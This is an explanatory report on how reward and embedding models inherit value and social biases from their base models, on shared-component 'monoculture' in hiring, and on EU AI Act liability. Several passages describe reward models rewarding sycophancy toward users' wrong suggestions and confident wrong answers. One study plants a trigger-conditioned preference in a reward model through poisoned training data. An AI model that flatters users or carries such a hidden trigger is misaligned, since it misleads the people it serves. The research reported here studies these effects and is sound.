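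Google's EmbeddingGemma 2, released in October 2026, turns text, images, audio and video into vectors that software can compare. It has 744 million weights, and Google built it from other components in all three ways that allow propagation. The audio encoder is a frozen copy of the one in two of Google's Gemma 4 language models. The text part and the image encoder also started from Gemma 4, but Google trained them further. For most of the training, Google trained the model to reproduce the vectors of a larger Google model, Gemini Embedding 2, by reducing the squared distance between the two models' vectors for the same input. In a final stage, Google instead trained it to separate matching from non-matching pairs.

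When Schechter Vera and colleagues grouped recordings by the similarity of their vectors, the groups had almost nothing to do with the speaker's gender (a score of 0.4 out of 100), which they count as avoiding a bias. But a simple classifier trained on the vectors scored 66.4 at recognising gender in a different set of recordings. This resembles the hidden bias in word embeddings. A search that ranks recordings by similarity may be largely unaffected by the speaker's gender, but a classifier a builder trains on the same vectors could still learn to use it.

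If a builder found a social bias in EmbeddingGemma 2's text vectors, it might have come from Gemma 4, from Gemini Embedding 2 or from the data used in the last stage of training. To find out which, the builder would have to retrain the model with one of them changed. The original training used about 2.9 trillion tokens, far more than most builders have the resources to repeat.

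## How reward models inherit values from their base models

A reward model usually runs only during another model's training. Developers typically build it from a pretrained language model, so its scores may depend on the language model's pretraining as well as on the human judgements they add.

### From language model to reward model

A language model ends in a layer that turns an internal vector into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, a developer usually takes a language model that already follows instructions and replaces this layer with a much smaller one that outputs a single number. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, the score is

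*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w* · *h*(*x*, *y*) + *b*

where *h* is the vector the model computes for the question and answer together. Only *w* and *b*, the weights of the small layer, are new. All the weights that produce *h* start out as the language model's training left them.

The developer then trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, in which a person or another AI has marked one answer as better. The usual method assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for comparisons between two items. It gives the probability that people prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ as

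exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) / [exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*₂))]

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a widely used test of reward models, give the matching loss for a pair with chosen answer *y*⁺ and rejected answer *y*⁻:

log(1 + exp(*r*(*x*, *y*⁻) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁺)))

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the formula gives the human choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the rejected answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

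### How the scores change another model

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Developers can also train a language model on the scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Besides rewarding high scores, the training penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer is

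π(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) · exp(β · *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Here π_base is the probability before this training, β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model has to name the greatest thing in the world and is equally likely to answer "freedom" or "love". The reward model scores "freedom" 1 point higher. If β is 1, the formula multiplies the probability of "freedom" by *e* (about 2.72) and leaves the probability of "love" unchanged. After rescaling, the model answers "freedom" 73% of the time and "love" 27%. If β is 2, "freedom" rises to 88%. But if the model had started with a 90% probability of answering "love", a β of 1 would only reduce it to 77%.

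A base model can therefore affect the result through both the starting probabilities and the reward. Developers have a practical reason to choose a reward model from the same family as the model they are training, because Malik and colleagues found that performance can drop significantly when the two have different lineages. If the two models share a preference, the effects add up. A model that already answers "freedom" 73% of the time would reach 88% after training with the same 1-point difference.

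Reward models shape only some of a current model's behaviour. For reasoning and agent tasks, developers often use a verifier instead, such as a program that checks mathematical answers (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Reward models matter more where no program can check the answer, as in personal advice or the job-screening tool's notes to recruiters.

### "Freedom" and "love"

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Brian Christian and colleagues, mainly at the University of Oxford, looked for inherited preferences in ten leading open reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how the models' rankings differed. One developer had trained two of the models on the same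 preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave them to variants of "Freedom".

The group tested this pattern more formally in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, published in January 2026. They used the same ten reward models, six based on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, with 2 to 27 billion weights. They varied the wording to produce 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To limit computation, they scored words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists instead of a whole vocabulary. From the first, they used 263 words related to agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), or communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family"). From the second, they used 2,040 moral terms.

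On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The groups' average ranks differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed bell curves, a random rank from the group that favours a kind of word would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time.

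The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. This makes the result more convincing, because a reward model that simply gave high scores to common or pleasant-sounding words would rank them high on both kinds of prompt. The reversal was less consistent for moral terms. On positive prompts, Llama-based models favoured words related to authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words related to care, loyalty and sanctity. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference kept the same direction on negative prompts, so it may reflect a preference for the words more than for the values.

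The preferences are also relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

### Tracing the preference to pretraining

If the preferences come from the base models, the base models should have them before any reward training. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. The same split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, and it again reversed on negative prompts.

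They also used the training formula backwards. For any two language models, one can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second. Apart from a constant, it is proportional to the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Used directly, this gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever produce. The group therefore weighted the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

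½(*p* + *q*) · (log *q* − log *p*)

where *p* is Gemma's probability for a token and *q* is Llama's. A word with probabilities of 10% and 40% scores 0.35. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million scores only about 0.000003, although its ratio is far larger. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "duty". The measure put all ten at the top of its list.

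For the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest calculated reward of more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. A builder therefore should not expect a larger model from the same family to avoid the difference.

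### Training on identical data

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base models, so the group trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. Like any comparison of base models from different suppliers, this one cannot show which property of the base model matters.

In the run on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model did the same for "families". The rankings then stabilised, and the gap remained until the end.

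Christian and colleagues trained further pairs of reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset to test whether more data would remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. The source of the data had little effect, but using about 100,000 comparisons offset the difference. In an exploratory test with Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma, that amount did not close the gap with either Llama or Gemma.

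Two public reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still had a striking gap in their preferences after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers used a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the preferences too, so these two models are weak evidence about ordinary reward training. The group's own runs have a similar limitation because they trained only small added matrices, and changing all the weights directly might overwrite more of what the base model learned.

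A likely reason these values persist is that preference data leave many comparisons undecided. People mark one answer as better because it is more accurate, clearer or safer. If few pairs compare an answer about independence with one about family, the training loss has little effect on how the model ranks the two. Text classifiers likewise kept a bias from pretraining when their fine-tuning data contained nothing about the group concerned. But nobody has yet shown which internal features carry the preference from the language model to the reward model.

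### From single words to full answers

People rarely ask an AI product for a one-word answer. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of two to nine tokens and found similar patterns, but these answers are still unlike ordinary replies.

Scores for single words call for caution because a preference for a word on its own can disappear or reverse in context. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) used nearly the same one-word question to score tokens that occur only in Standard American English texts or only in dialect texts, such as "lil". Across ten reward models, the dialect tokens scored an average of 0.55 points higher. When the same models scored complete reasoning problems with their answers, they favoured the standard version of algorithm problems by 0.43 points and the African American English version of planning problems by 0.14. This caution applies less directly to "freedom"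 and "love", which are sensible answers to the question, than to a fragment such as "lil".

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on full answers. Some of these models had the same training pipeline but different base models. In one experiment, the researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly, added a user's suggested answer to the prompt, and measured how often the model preferred the suggestion.

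| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Replacing Llama with Qwen in the Skywork pipeline changed agreement with wrong suggestions by 7 percentage points. The two reward models that different developers built on Llama 8B differed by 27 points. For this bias, the developer's data and training appear to have mattered more than the base model, although the comparison is rough because each model had its own set of questions.

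Fein and colleagues also found that all five models preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same answer stated with doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Newer reward models had overcorrected for an earlier preference for long answers, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

For simple biases, the group removed a direction from the model's vectors, as SentDebias does for gender. If *p* is the direction, with length 1, that separates hesitant answers from direct ones, they replaced the vector *h* with

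*h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

This removes any difference along *p* before the final layer computes the score. It reduced the biases related to length, doubt and an answer's position in a list, with little loss on RewardBench 2. It did not work for the bias related to agreement with users, because the same direction also carried information about which answer was right. Inherited values might be similarly hard to remove, but the group did not test them.

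### Dialect, race and gender

Social biases in reward models follow no single pattern. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American Language than on mainstream white English. The models frequently gave the dialect lower scores, and they favoured mainstream replies even when the user had written in dialect. A developer who trained a chatbot on these scores could teach it to answer dialect speakers in mainstream English.

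Elle's later results are less uniform. Eight of the ten reward models had a statistically significant preference between standard English and the dialect, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. The base model did not determine the direction either. One laboratory built two reward models from Llama 8B. The one built from the plain version favoured standard English by 0.41 points, and the one built from the instruction-tuned version favoured the dialect by 0.19. The studies also measured different things. Elle changed the wording of the problem and kept the answer the same, so it could not detect a preference for replies in mainstream English.

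Preference data are another source of bias. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested reward models trained on several open datasets, using short prefixes that mention a demographic group. Racial and gender bias appeared with every model design, which the paper takes as a sign that the bias comes from the datasets. The results would also fit a bias that all the base models had learned from similar web text. Adding balanced examples to the preference data reduced the bias, whatever its origin.

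A reward model's leaderboard rank is a poor indicator of such faults. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading open models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones. Averaging across the categories hid this because the opposite preferences cancelled out. The models that avoided stereotypes most strongly sometimes preferred an irrelevant answer to a coherent one that contained a stereotype.

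Developers still rely on these rankings. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared possible base models for a reward model by their benchmark scores and found that the highest-scoring reward model did not always produce the best-aligned language model. A developer who chooses a base this way would not learn whether it favours agency or communion.

### Evidence from trained models

All these studies measure only the reward model. Whether its preferences reach a product requires an experiment that trains another model.

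Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, provide one. They trained the same language model with an original reward model and with a version whose biases they had reduced. Their method changes only *w*, the weights of the final layer. For a feature such as length, they estimated the direction *C* in which the vector *h* changes as an answer gets longer. They then subtracted part of *w* along that direction:

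*w*′ = *w* − λ · [(*w* · *C*) / (*C* · *C*)] · *C*

If λ is 1, the score no longer responds to movement along *C*. A smaller λ leaves part of this effect. The group chose λ separately for each feature so that the edited model still agreed with most human preferences. They also combined several edits.

Two small language models were trained using a reward model based on Mistral 7B. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the quality of their answers from 1 to 10 and judged them for unnecessary length and flattery.

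| Model and training | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

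Only the reward model's final layer was changed, so the results are direct evidence that the reward model's biases affected the trained models. Qwen's answers grew by 57 words and barely improved with the original reward, but grew by 11 words and improved more with the edited one. The effect may be unusually large, because the Mistral reward model was the most biased of the five Liu and colleagues studied, as measured by a test where style conflicts with human preference. It agreed with people on only 20.3% of the test's pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

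Reinforcement learning sometimes passes on only a small part of a reward model's preference to the language model. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a preference by adding marked examples to a reward model's training data. The reward model then scored a certain kind of answer about 0.5 points higher when a document in the prompt contained a trigger. After reinforcement learning, the corresponding signal in the language model was only 0.08 on one dataset and 0.12 on another, about 17% to 23% of the original.

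These percentages do not give a general rate of transmission, because reward gaps and changes in behaviour are measured in different units. In the formula for ideal training, when β is 1, a reward difference of 0.5 raises the probability of one of two equally likely answers from 50% to 62%. The same difference raises an answer that starts at 1% to only 1.6%. A bias in a reward model could therefore visibly change a common behaviour while barely affecting a rare one.

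*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that the race and gender of the people shown in images predicted the scores that image reward models gave. Any developer who selects images by those scores therefore also filters by race and gender, probably without intending to. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced social bias through two sets of human judgements about images, the reward models trained on them, and a video model fine-tuned with each reward model.

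Both sets of judgements strongly favoured images of white people, and the reward models amplified the social biases in their data. Cai and colleagues then generated videos of "a person" doing 42 activities, such as baking or fishing, and had three other AI models label the person's apparent gender and ethnicity. Fine-tuning with a reward model that favoured men or women shifted the videos towards the favoured gender. It also made a person's apparent gender and ethnicity more stable from frame to frame, so the biased portrayals looked more consistent. The change after fine-tuning is evidence that bias passes from the reward model to the product, though the labelling models may also be biased.

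None of this shows that a reward model's base model affects the final product. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, but it mainly examines the language model's own starting point. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference datasets, either with a reward model or directly on the preference pairs. They then gave the models situations such as someone having to comment on a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model put on being informative and on being kind.

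Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did throughout training, whichever dataset or training method the group used. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, after which the two models stayed apart. The runs with a reward model used the same one for both, so the gap must come from the language models themselves, through π_base in the formula. However, the balance between information and kindness that the models tried to project converged to about 0.7 in all four runs with the shared reward model, but stayed different in the runs without one. This may reflect the reward model's own influence, although Murthy and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data.

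In the most relevant comparison for inherited preferences, *PoEM* (2026) trained a language model with each of five small Skywork reward models, which had the same preference data but different Llama and Qwen bases. It then found the mixture of these language models that best matched one trained with a larger, Llama-based Skywork reward model. Most of the weight went to the model trained with the Llama 3B reward model, and the rest went to the one trained with Qwen 4B. Shared lineage might explain this result. Size and general quality don't readily explain it, because the Qwen reward model is larger and scores slightly higher on RewardBench 2.

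The same experiment also suggests that preference data matter a great deal. A combination of the five Skywork reward models explained 87% of the variance in the larger model's scores for answers to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups explained 55%, though at least some of them were also less accurate. Reward models trained on the same data therefore agree closely on ordinary answers, even when their bases differ.

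The *PoEM* comparison covers only one target model and does not measure agency or communion. To test whether preferences for these values reach users, researchers would have to train copies of one language model with reward models that differ only in their base, then compare full answers to questions where both values matter, such as whether to leave a family business for a job abroad.

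## Repeated errors when many products share a component

When many builders choose the same component, their products may fail the same people, even if the component is no worse than the alternatives. Attackers can cause such shared failures deliberately, as in the CLIP attacks, where one perturbation damaged many models, but ordinary errors can also coincide across products.

Suppose five employers each reject 20% of applicants, and everyone applies to all five. If the employers decide independently, the share of applicants who get five rejections is

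0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or 0.032%. If all five use the same screening model in the same way, they reject the same people, and the share is 20%, which is 625 times as many. Out of 100,000 applicants, 20,000 would have no offer instead of 32. An auditor who examined one employer at a time would see no difference, because each still rejects 20%. The average applicant also gets one rejection in both cases.

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. The term first referred to many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended it to systems that share only some components, such as training data or a base model.

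### Testing the component-sharing hypothesis

The group's component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with shared components will more often fail the same people. They call this result outcome homogenisation and measure it as

*H* = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

In the example of the five employers, *H* is 1 if they decide independently and 625 if they decide identically. Dividing by the failure rates matters because inaccurate systems often fail the same person by chance.

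Bommasani, Creel and colleagues first tested shared training data. They used German Credit (1,000 loan contracts), US census survey records on 3.6 million people, and LSAC (data about law students). For each dataset, they trained models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people's records or each on different people's records from the same dataset.

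The error rates were almost the same in both conditions, but the models with shared records generally failed the same people more often. This pattern held, with exceptions, across four kinds of model, but the gap closed as the datasets grew. Because the two conditions differ so little, the result is good evidence that shared data can make errors coincide. In the census data, the effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, where *H* stayed near 1. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

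The results for shared pretrained models were mixed. For images, the group built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They either trained a model from scratch, fine-tuned CLIP or trained a simple classifier on a frozen CLIP. Under the hypothesis, the frozen CLIP should produce the most homogenisation and training from scratch the least. The frozen CLIP produced more than fine-tuning, but training from scratch produced the most. The group suspects that models trained only on the celebrity photographs learned quirks of that dataset, which CLIP's broader training helped to prevent. The models trained from scratch also shared data, since both tasks used the same photographs.

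For text, they adapted RoBERTa to four tasks, including classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. The datasets had no people in common, so the researchers could compare results only by gender. A frozen encoder again produced more homogenisation than fine-tuning, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning can overwrite some of an encoder's biases. But a third method, which leaves 99.92% of the weights unchanged, produced about as little homogenisation as full fine-tuning. The number of shared weights is therefore a poor predictor of how often products will fail together.

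### When a shared encoder makes joint failure more likely

The theoretical paper *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a condition under which sharing a pretrained model matters. Let *q* be the probability that a product built on a particular pretrained model fails a given person. If *k* builders fine-tune the same model independently, the probability that all their products fail that person is the average of *q*ᵏ over the models they might have shared. If each builder starts from a separately trained model, it is the *k*th power of the average *q*. The probability is never lower with a shared model than with separate ones.

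Suppose half of the possible encoders lead to a 40% risk of failure for a certain applicant and the other half lead to none, so the average risk is 20%. The chance that all five products fail the applicant is 0.032% with separate encoders, as before. With one shared encoder, it is half of 0.4⁵, or 0.512%, which is 16 times as high. If every encoder led to a 20% risk, sharing one would make no difference. Sharing therefore does the most harm when encoders differ in whom they fail, because another encoder would then have protected some of the people the shared one fails.

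Cohen and colleagues also distinguish failures caused by the data from failures caused by chance during training. Retraining with different random starting points can keep chance failures from coinciding, but it can't supply missing data. A group that makes up one in 1,000 people has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 randomly chosen records, and less than a 1% chance of being absent from 5,000. If the group is absent, every model trained on those records may fail its members. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data solves this problem. Similarly, builders generally can't repair a blind spot in a shared pretrained model by repeating the fine-tuning.

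### Why a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

A shared algorithm can also harm the employers who use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

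In one version, called the Mallows model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm, and the factor is 2 for a firm's own ranking and 2.2 for the shared one. A firm's own ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking 60%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

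| This firm's choice | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The shared ranking | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, their hires average 6.19, slightly less than the 6.21 they would average if each firm used its own ranking.

The loss comes from the second hire. The firm that hires second always gets the second choice on a shared ranking, whereas with separate rankings it can often still get its own first choice because the other firm preferred someone else. In this example, sharing a ranking raises the average value of the first hire from 7.14 to 7.39 but lowers that of the second from 5.27 to 5.00.

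Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in the Mallows model this can happen no matter how accurate the firms' own rankings are, as long as the shared ranking is only somewhat more accurate. A much more accurate shared ranking improves hiring overall. The losses in their examples are modest, about 4% in one case with normally distributed errors. Under other assumptions about ranking errors, sharing makes no difference or helps.

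### One supplier and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated rejection using real data from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Different companies shared 42 of the models. More often, different pymetrics models scored the same applicant, using the same stored game results for up to 330 days. The study is therefore mainly about shared components, not identical algorithms.

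On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and the researchers expect that employers rejected most of these. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every decision were independent and had the average rejection rate, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also significantly lower than the observed figures. The figure for ten applications is less certain than the others because only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4% of them is about 20 people.

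Bommasani, Bana and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US employers. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. But the fictitious CVs were designed to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and several employers may have good reasons to reject the same person. The group had no separate measure of ability, so it could not tell how many of the repeated rejections it found were mistakes.

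They also ran 495 of the models on 939 applicants. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. When the researchers considered only models for jobs that similar applicants had sought, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

Combining all the employers' results hid differences between racial groups at individual positions. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual US test for discrimination. When each position was tested separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions.

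### Errors among separately trained language models

Models can also make the same errors without any known shared component. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set and 42% on the other. Random guessing would give about 33% and 13%.

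On the second set, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for those with the same base architecture. These differences are consistent with the component-sharing hypothesis, since such models often share data or weights. But accurate models also tended to make the same errors when they came from different companies and had different architectures, and this finding does not identify the cause of the similarity.

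The group then had 20 language models rank CVs for a simulated job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, even when the employers picked their models at random. If each employer had instead chosen applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable. Still, a builder who switches to another company's model may avoid fewer repeated errors than expected.

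*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Possible causes include overlapping web data, similar designs and similar training on human feedback. The comparison cannot separate their effects, and answers to some of the questions may have been in the training data.

Some agreement may come from the difficulty of the questions. Suppose half of all applicants have a 10% risk of rejection at each of five employers and the other half have a 30% risk. The average is still 20%, and the employers still decide independently about each person, but all five now reject 0.122% of applicants, almost four times the original 0.032%. Hard questions can make language models seem related in the same way. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two sets of questions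 and accounted for difficulty. The excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This correction can also hide a real shared weakness. Researchers estimate a question's difficulty from the models' answers, so a question looks hard if a shared weakness makes all the models get it wrong. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but they did find it when they added models from other companies. They could not determine which explanation was right.

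A single unusual model can also distort the results. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest shared pattern across 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small Llama model. After a correction for guessing, only a marginal pattern remained, and it came from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. Near-duplicates are an extreme case of sharing, so this result is weak evidence about models from unrelated suppliers.

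### What sharing can improve

A shared component may be more accurate than the alternatives because many builders can pool the cost of testing it. Suppose it lowers the rate of wrongful rejections from 20% to 2%. Someone who applies to five employers would then get an average of 0.1 wrongful rejections instead of 1. But all five employers would wrongly reject the same 2% of applicants, whereas only 0.032% would be wrongly rejected by all five if the employers used separate, less accurate systems with independent errors. The choice depends on how much worse it is for one person to be wrongly rejected five times than for five people to be wrongly rejected once each. Separate systems trained on similar data would have less of an advantage because their errors would overlap.

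A supplier can also fix a shared component once, and every product that adopts the new version gets the fix. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) add in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination may be easier to find and remove in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many.

They also question whether a shared algorithm excludes more people from work. If the number of jobs is fixed and employers fill them all, the same number of candidates will be left without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. An employer whose first choice has taken another job moves down the list. In the simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all employers used one model, because they had more offers to choose from. With the shared model, applying to 30 employers instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared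 with a sevenfold increase when employers chose at random. People with little time to apply were therefore at less of a disadvantage.

This argument applies only to products where one user's loss is another's gain. If every image-description tool misreads the same medicine label, no user benefits from the error.

A shared algorithm can combine the advantages of separate ones. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires using a shared ranking that averaged their independent estimates. Separate rankings did almost as well, and a shared ranking based on a single estimate did worst. The benefit came from many independent judgements, which a single encoder does not provide. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that averaging is practical in real markets, since someone would still have to pay for all the separate assessments.

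They consider the loss of experimentation perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. If the first few candidates of a certain kind happen to do badly, employers who all learn from the same records may never hire another. In their simulations, groups that kept separate records and always chose what looked best to them were collectively more likely to identify the better of two options.

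## Who is answerable under European law

When a shared component fails in many products at once, each person harmed still has to find someone to hold responsible. Two European Union laws do much to determine who that is. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives companies duties to meet before anything goes wrong, and public authorities can fine companies that neglect them. The Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets people claim compensation for injuries and damaged property.

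The two laws apply differently to different products. Suppose the builder of the job-screening tool downloaded a free embedding model that ranks women's CVs lower for engineering jobs. Suppose also that another company sells a household robot whose image encoder fails to recognise a woman sitting on the floor, and the robot drives into her and breaks her wrist.

### Who becomes the provider

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system. A provider is whoever places an AI system on the market under their own name. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The builder of the screening tool is therefore the provider of a high-risk system from the start. It has to manage risks, examine its data for bias, document the system and make it suitably accurate and robust. The employer who uses the tool is a "deployer"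 and has lighter duties, such as arranging human oversight and keeping the tool's logs for at least six months.

Article 25 covers companies that later take over the provider's role. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, as a recruitment agency would by reselling the screening tool under its own brand. An employer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system, which could include retraining the classifier on its own hiring records. A company that uses an ordinary document-search system to rank applicants becomes the provider too, because that use makes the system high-risk.

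In all these cases, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, made this duty more specific. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for purposes such as testing.

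The duty has two limits. It does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one, so the developer of the document-search system could avoid it with a sentence in the terms of use. It also covers only known limitations. Article 25 does not require the developer to test a search system for gender bias, and a developer who never did so has no known bias to disclose.

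The supplier of the free embedding model owes the builder nothing under this rule, because it did not supply an AI system. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Another paragraph of Article 25 covers component suppliers.

### The agreement with component suppliers

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the builder had bought its embedding model from a company, the agreement could oblige that company to share the results of its bias tests and give notice before changing the model.

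The Omnibus also made it possible to fine companies that breach Article 25(4) or the duty to help a new provider. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a supplier with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a supplier with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends these lower caps to "small mid-caps", a new category of companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

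None of this helps a builder who uses a free model. Article 25(4) exempts third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. *Recital 89* encourages these suppliers to publish model cards and data sheets, short documents that describe a model or dataset, but a recital only helps people interpret a law and creates no duties.

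The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things that require an agreement, as a separate item from "components", but did not add it to the exemption. The exemption probably covers free embedding models anyway. It expressly leaves out general-purpose models, which would be pointless if it covered no models, and Recital 103 of the Act counts models among open-source components. A builder might still argue that an embedding model is a model, not a component, and that its supplier therefore has to sign an agreement.

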